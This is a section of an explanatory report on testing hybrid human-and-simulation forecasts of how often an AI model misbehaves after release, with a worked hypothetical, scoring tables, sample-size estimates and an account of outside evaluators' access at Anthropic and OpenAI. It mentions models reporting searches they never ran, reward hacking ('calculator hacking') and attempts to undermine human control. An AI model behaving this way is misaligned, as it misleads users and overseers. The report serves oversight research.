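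## How a hybrid forecast of a model release could be made and tested

No published study has tested a hybrid forecast on an AI release, but Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, which use forecasts to check developers, supplies part of the procedure.

### Prediction evaluations

Chan's main example is a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. The developer submits a model and its test results. The regulator then writes new tests of the same kind with more varied prompts, describes them to the developer's staff, and watches to make sure nobody runs them. For each test, the staff predict whether the model will succeed, and the regulator compares their predictions with the results. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator can demand more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

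The regulator has to decide how much the forecasters may know and do. It could describe only some of the tests, or limit the staff's time, computing power and contact with the model. If the limits are too strict, even people who understand the model well will fail to predict the results. A developer that runs the final tests itself could adjust the results to match its predictions, so someone else has to check them.

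Chan doubts that the exercise is always worthwhile. A developer that isn't sure its results will carry over could run more tests. If the model keeps passing, the developer may have good reason for confidence even if some results were surprising. Everyone may also predict test results about equally badly, in which case a poor score would be little evidence about a particular developer.

When a test takes an afternoon, running more tests is clearly better than forecasting. Forecasts are more useful for behavior in public use, which no test can measure before release. A numerical forecast also commits the developer to a claim that can turn out to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A forecast of 40 invented search results per 100,000 replies would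 be such a claim.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer plans to replace the model behind its chatbot with a candidate that can also search a user's files. One known misbehavior of the current model is reporting the results of a search it never ran, which it does in 20 of every 100,000 replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

The developer freezes the candidate model, the software around it and the instructions for the AI grader. Five people, some of them outsiders, learn the current rate, read a list of the changes and spend a day using the model. Working separately, they forecast rates of 30, 40, 60, 90 and 120 per 100,000. The person who says 60 expects a tenth of replies to involve file searches, with 420 false reports per 100,000 of those replies and the old rate in the rest:

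0.1 × 420 + 0.9 × 20 = 42 + 18 = 60

The developer also runs a simulated deployment on old conversations, which gives a rate of 45. It then averages the forecasts on a log scale, so that a forecast twice as high as another counts the same at any level. On that scale, the average of the five people's forecasts is 60. The developer has too few past releases to estimate weights, so it gives half the weight to the crowd and a quarter each to the previous rate and the simulation:

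20^(1/4) × 45^(1/4) × 60^(1/2) ≈ 42

After release, the grader flags 104 of 200,000 real replies, or 52 per 100,000. The last column of the table shows how much each forecast's total logarithmic penalty over 100,000 replies exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true rate.

| Forecast | Rate per 100,000 | Wrong by a factor of | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | 20 | 2.60 | 17.7 |
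| Simulation | 45 | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| Average of previous rate and simulation | 30 | 1.73 | 6.6 |
| Crowd | 60 | 1.15 | 0.6 |
| Hybrid | 42 | 1.23 | 1.0 |

The hybrid did worse than the crowd and the simulation because a quarter of its weight was on a previous rate that was far too low. The result shows that the previous rate was a poor forecast. But with only 104 flagged replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 63, which is too wide a range to tell whether the crowd or the simulation was more accurate.

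The third row shows what the developer could have forecast without people. A reader who compared the hybrid only with the previous rate would credit people with an improvement that came partly from the simulation.

### What to ask people

The previous rate is hard to beat when little has changed, so people could help most by judging which rates will change. OpenAI's simulation did not reliably predict this. A developer could ask each forecaster for the probability that a rate will change by a factor of at least 1.5, then give the previous rate less weight when that probability is high. In the example, dropping the previous rate and averaging the other two forecasts equally gives 52, which is exactly right only because the numbers are invented. The developer would have to choose such a rule before seeing any results.

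People may also know which new features make past data misleading. Old conversations contain no file searches, so the simulation cannot measure how often those searches go wrong. A product manager might have a good idea of how many people will use the feature, and a tester can estimate how often it fails. If a tester runs 500 file searches and sees two false reports, the estimate is 400 per 100,000. The true rate could be from about 50 to 1,400, but even that range is much better than no information.

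An engineer could also warn that the simulation differs from the real product. Such differences caused most of the error in OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking. Someone who had noticed them might not have known the right rate, but could have told the developer not to rely on the simulated one.

Forecasters should write down their reasons as well as their numbers. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well, so that a developer can't do well by exaggerating every risk to avoid a penalty for underestimates. Written reasons would also let someone check afterward whether a good forecast came from a correct explanation.

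### Keeping forecasts independent

People need to give their forecasts before they see the simulated rate. If the five forecasters saw it first and each moved halfway toward it on the log scale, the simulation's real weight would be a half instead of the quarter assigned by the formula, and the crowd's own judgment would have only a quarter.

One solution is to have people record a forecast, show them the simulated rate, and then have them record a second forecast. The first forecasts go into the formula. The second show how well people adjust a machine's forecast, so a single release can test both kinds of hybrid. The previous rate is harder to hide because staff probably know it already, so its real influence will be larger than its weight in the formula.

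Staff may also have reasons to forecast dishonestly or to change the result. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch may forecast too low a rate, and an engineer who could win a prize for forecasting a high rate has a reason to leave a fault unfixed. A prediction market with real money would make this worse, since staff could trade on test results that others haven't seen. Scoring forecasts and awarding small prizes, without trading, would reduce the temptation. People who can alter the model or the grader could tell the other forecasters what they know without making forecasts themselves. This would lose some of the best-informed forecasts but keep much of the information behind them.

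### When a warning changes the outcome

A forecast can look wrong because the developer acted on it. If the crowd's forecast of 60 leads the developer to fix the fault, and the rate after release is 15, the forecast is four times the actual rate even if it was right about the original model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Allowing this time is sensible for safety but makes forecasts harder to score.

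Forecasters should therefore predict what would happen if the developer released a specified version of the model and its surrounding software without further changes. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

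The wording of the condition also matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 20 or 80, so the expected rate is 50. The developer still has tests to run, and will release the model 90 percent of the time if the rate is 20 but only 30 percent of the time if it is 80. If the model is released, the chance that its rate is 80 is

0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25%

The expected rate is then 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35. A forecaster asked about the rate "if the model is released" could correctly answer 35. But if the developer skipped the remaining tests because of this forecast, it would release a model with an expected rate of 50. The question should be what the rate would be if the developer released this version regardless of what the remaining tests found.

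Cancelling the forecast whenever the developer changes or withholds the model would distort the record. Forecasts that are too high would often stop a release and never be scored, so the scored forecasts would look too optimistic on average.

A better approach is to keep a copy of the original version and have it answer conversations collected after the fixed model's release. OpenAI used a similar replay to find out why its GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong. The result is still simulated, so it may share the earlier simulation's faults and make that forecast look more accurate than it is. For a harmless behavior, such as asking needless questions, the developer could instead give the original version to a small random group of users.

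### How large a test would need to be

A fair test would compare the hybrid with the crowd alone and with the best forecast the developer can make without people. The test could score each category by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the forecast is wrong. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.75, which is typical of OpenAI's simulations, would score 0.56.

The number of cases required depends on how much the difference between two methods' errors varies from one category to another. In the eight GPT-5.4 categories whose rates were listed earlier, we can compare the previous rate with a log-scale average of the previous and simulated rates. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If it is 0.5 for the hybrid and its rival, and the hybrid's error is smaller by g on average, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent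 significance level requires about

7.85 × (0.5 / g)²

independent cases. If the hybrid reduces the typical error from a factor of 1.75 to 1.58, then g is 0.1 and the test needs 196 cases. If it reduces the error to 1.43, g is 0.2 and 49 cases are enough.

The table assumes 20 categories per release. One surprise can affect many of them, so they are not independent cases, and the table uses Clemen and Winkler's formula for dependent sources.

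| Correlation between categories | Releases needed, error falls to 1.58 | Releases needed, error falls to 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 17 |

Nobody knows the right correlation, but zero is too optimistic because a fixed bias in the simulation would affect many categories in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.1 and four releases a year, a developer could detect the larger improvement in two years and the smaller one in a little over seven. Requiring the hybrid to beat both rivals, with a correction for making two comparisons, would add about a fifth to both times.

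Adding categories helps less than adding releases. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the list to 40 categories reduces the number of releases needed for the smaller improvement only from 29 to 25. Very rare behaviors add little because their measured rates are uncertain. With 20 flagged replies, chance typically moves the rate by about 22 percent. The organizers should use the forecasts, not the results, to choose which categories to leave out. Otherwise they would tend to drop the cases where a feared failure did not occur.

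Five companies with four releases each could supply 20 releases a year, though similar training methods might make their surprises correlated too. Including minor updates would add more. But if nothing important changes between versions, repeating the previous version's rate will work well as a forecast, and the test will not show whether people can recognize the releases where that rate is a poor guide.

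### Who could run a test

Developers could start immediately by following Chan's suggestion to add low-stakes predictions to the evaluations they already run and vary how much time and information forecasters get. OpenAI already has simulated rates, a grader and real conversations to check forecasts against, so it would only need to collect people's forecasts. But outsiders would have to trust the company to grade its own predictions.

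Until recently, outside testers had little chance to do this themselves. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Testers therefore could not be sure they would be allowed to publish a forecast that reflected badly on OpenAI.

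Anthropic now gives outsiders much more access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Under the earlier terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, although it removed nothing.

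Under the new arrangement, a company has no veto but can still withhold much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

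Redactions might damage a forecasting test less. If METR could publish its forecasts and the measured rates, readers could calculate the scores even if its reasoning stayed secret. They would still have to trust the measured rates, so METR would need to check the grader and the sample of conversations.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can receive evaluation data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)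 says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These conversations may matter as much to a hybrid forecast as the data, because engineers know which features are about to change. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

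None of the announced assignments includes forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so a first trial could forecast how often a model will misbehave when the company's own staff use it. The results would arrive sooner, and the forecasts could cover models that may never be released. But employees use AI differently from the public, so good forecasts of internal use would be only indirect evidence about a release.

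Transluce's agreement shows how outsiders might register a forecast in advance. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete, unredacted findings. An evaluator with similar terms could give the committee a dated forecast before a release and ask to publish it once the model is public. The committee could then confirm that nobody had changed the forecast after seeing the results.
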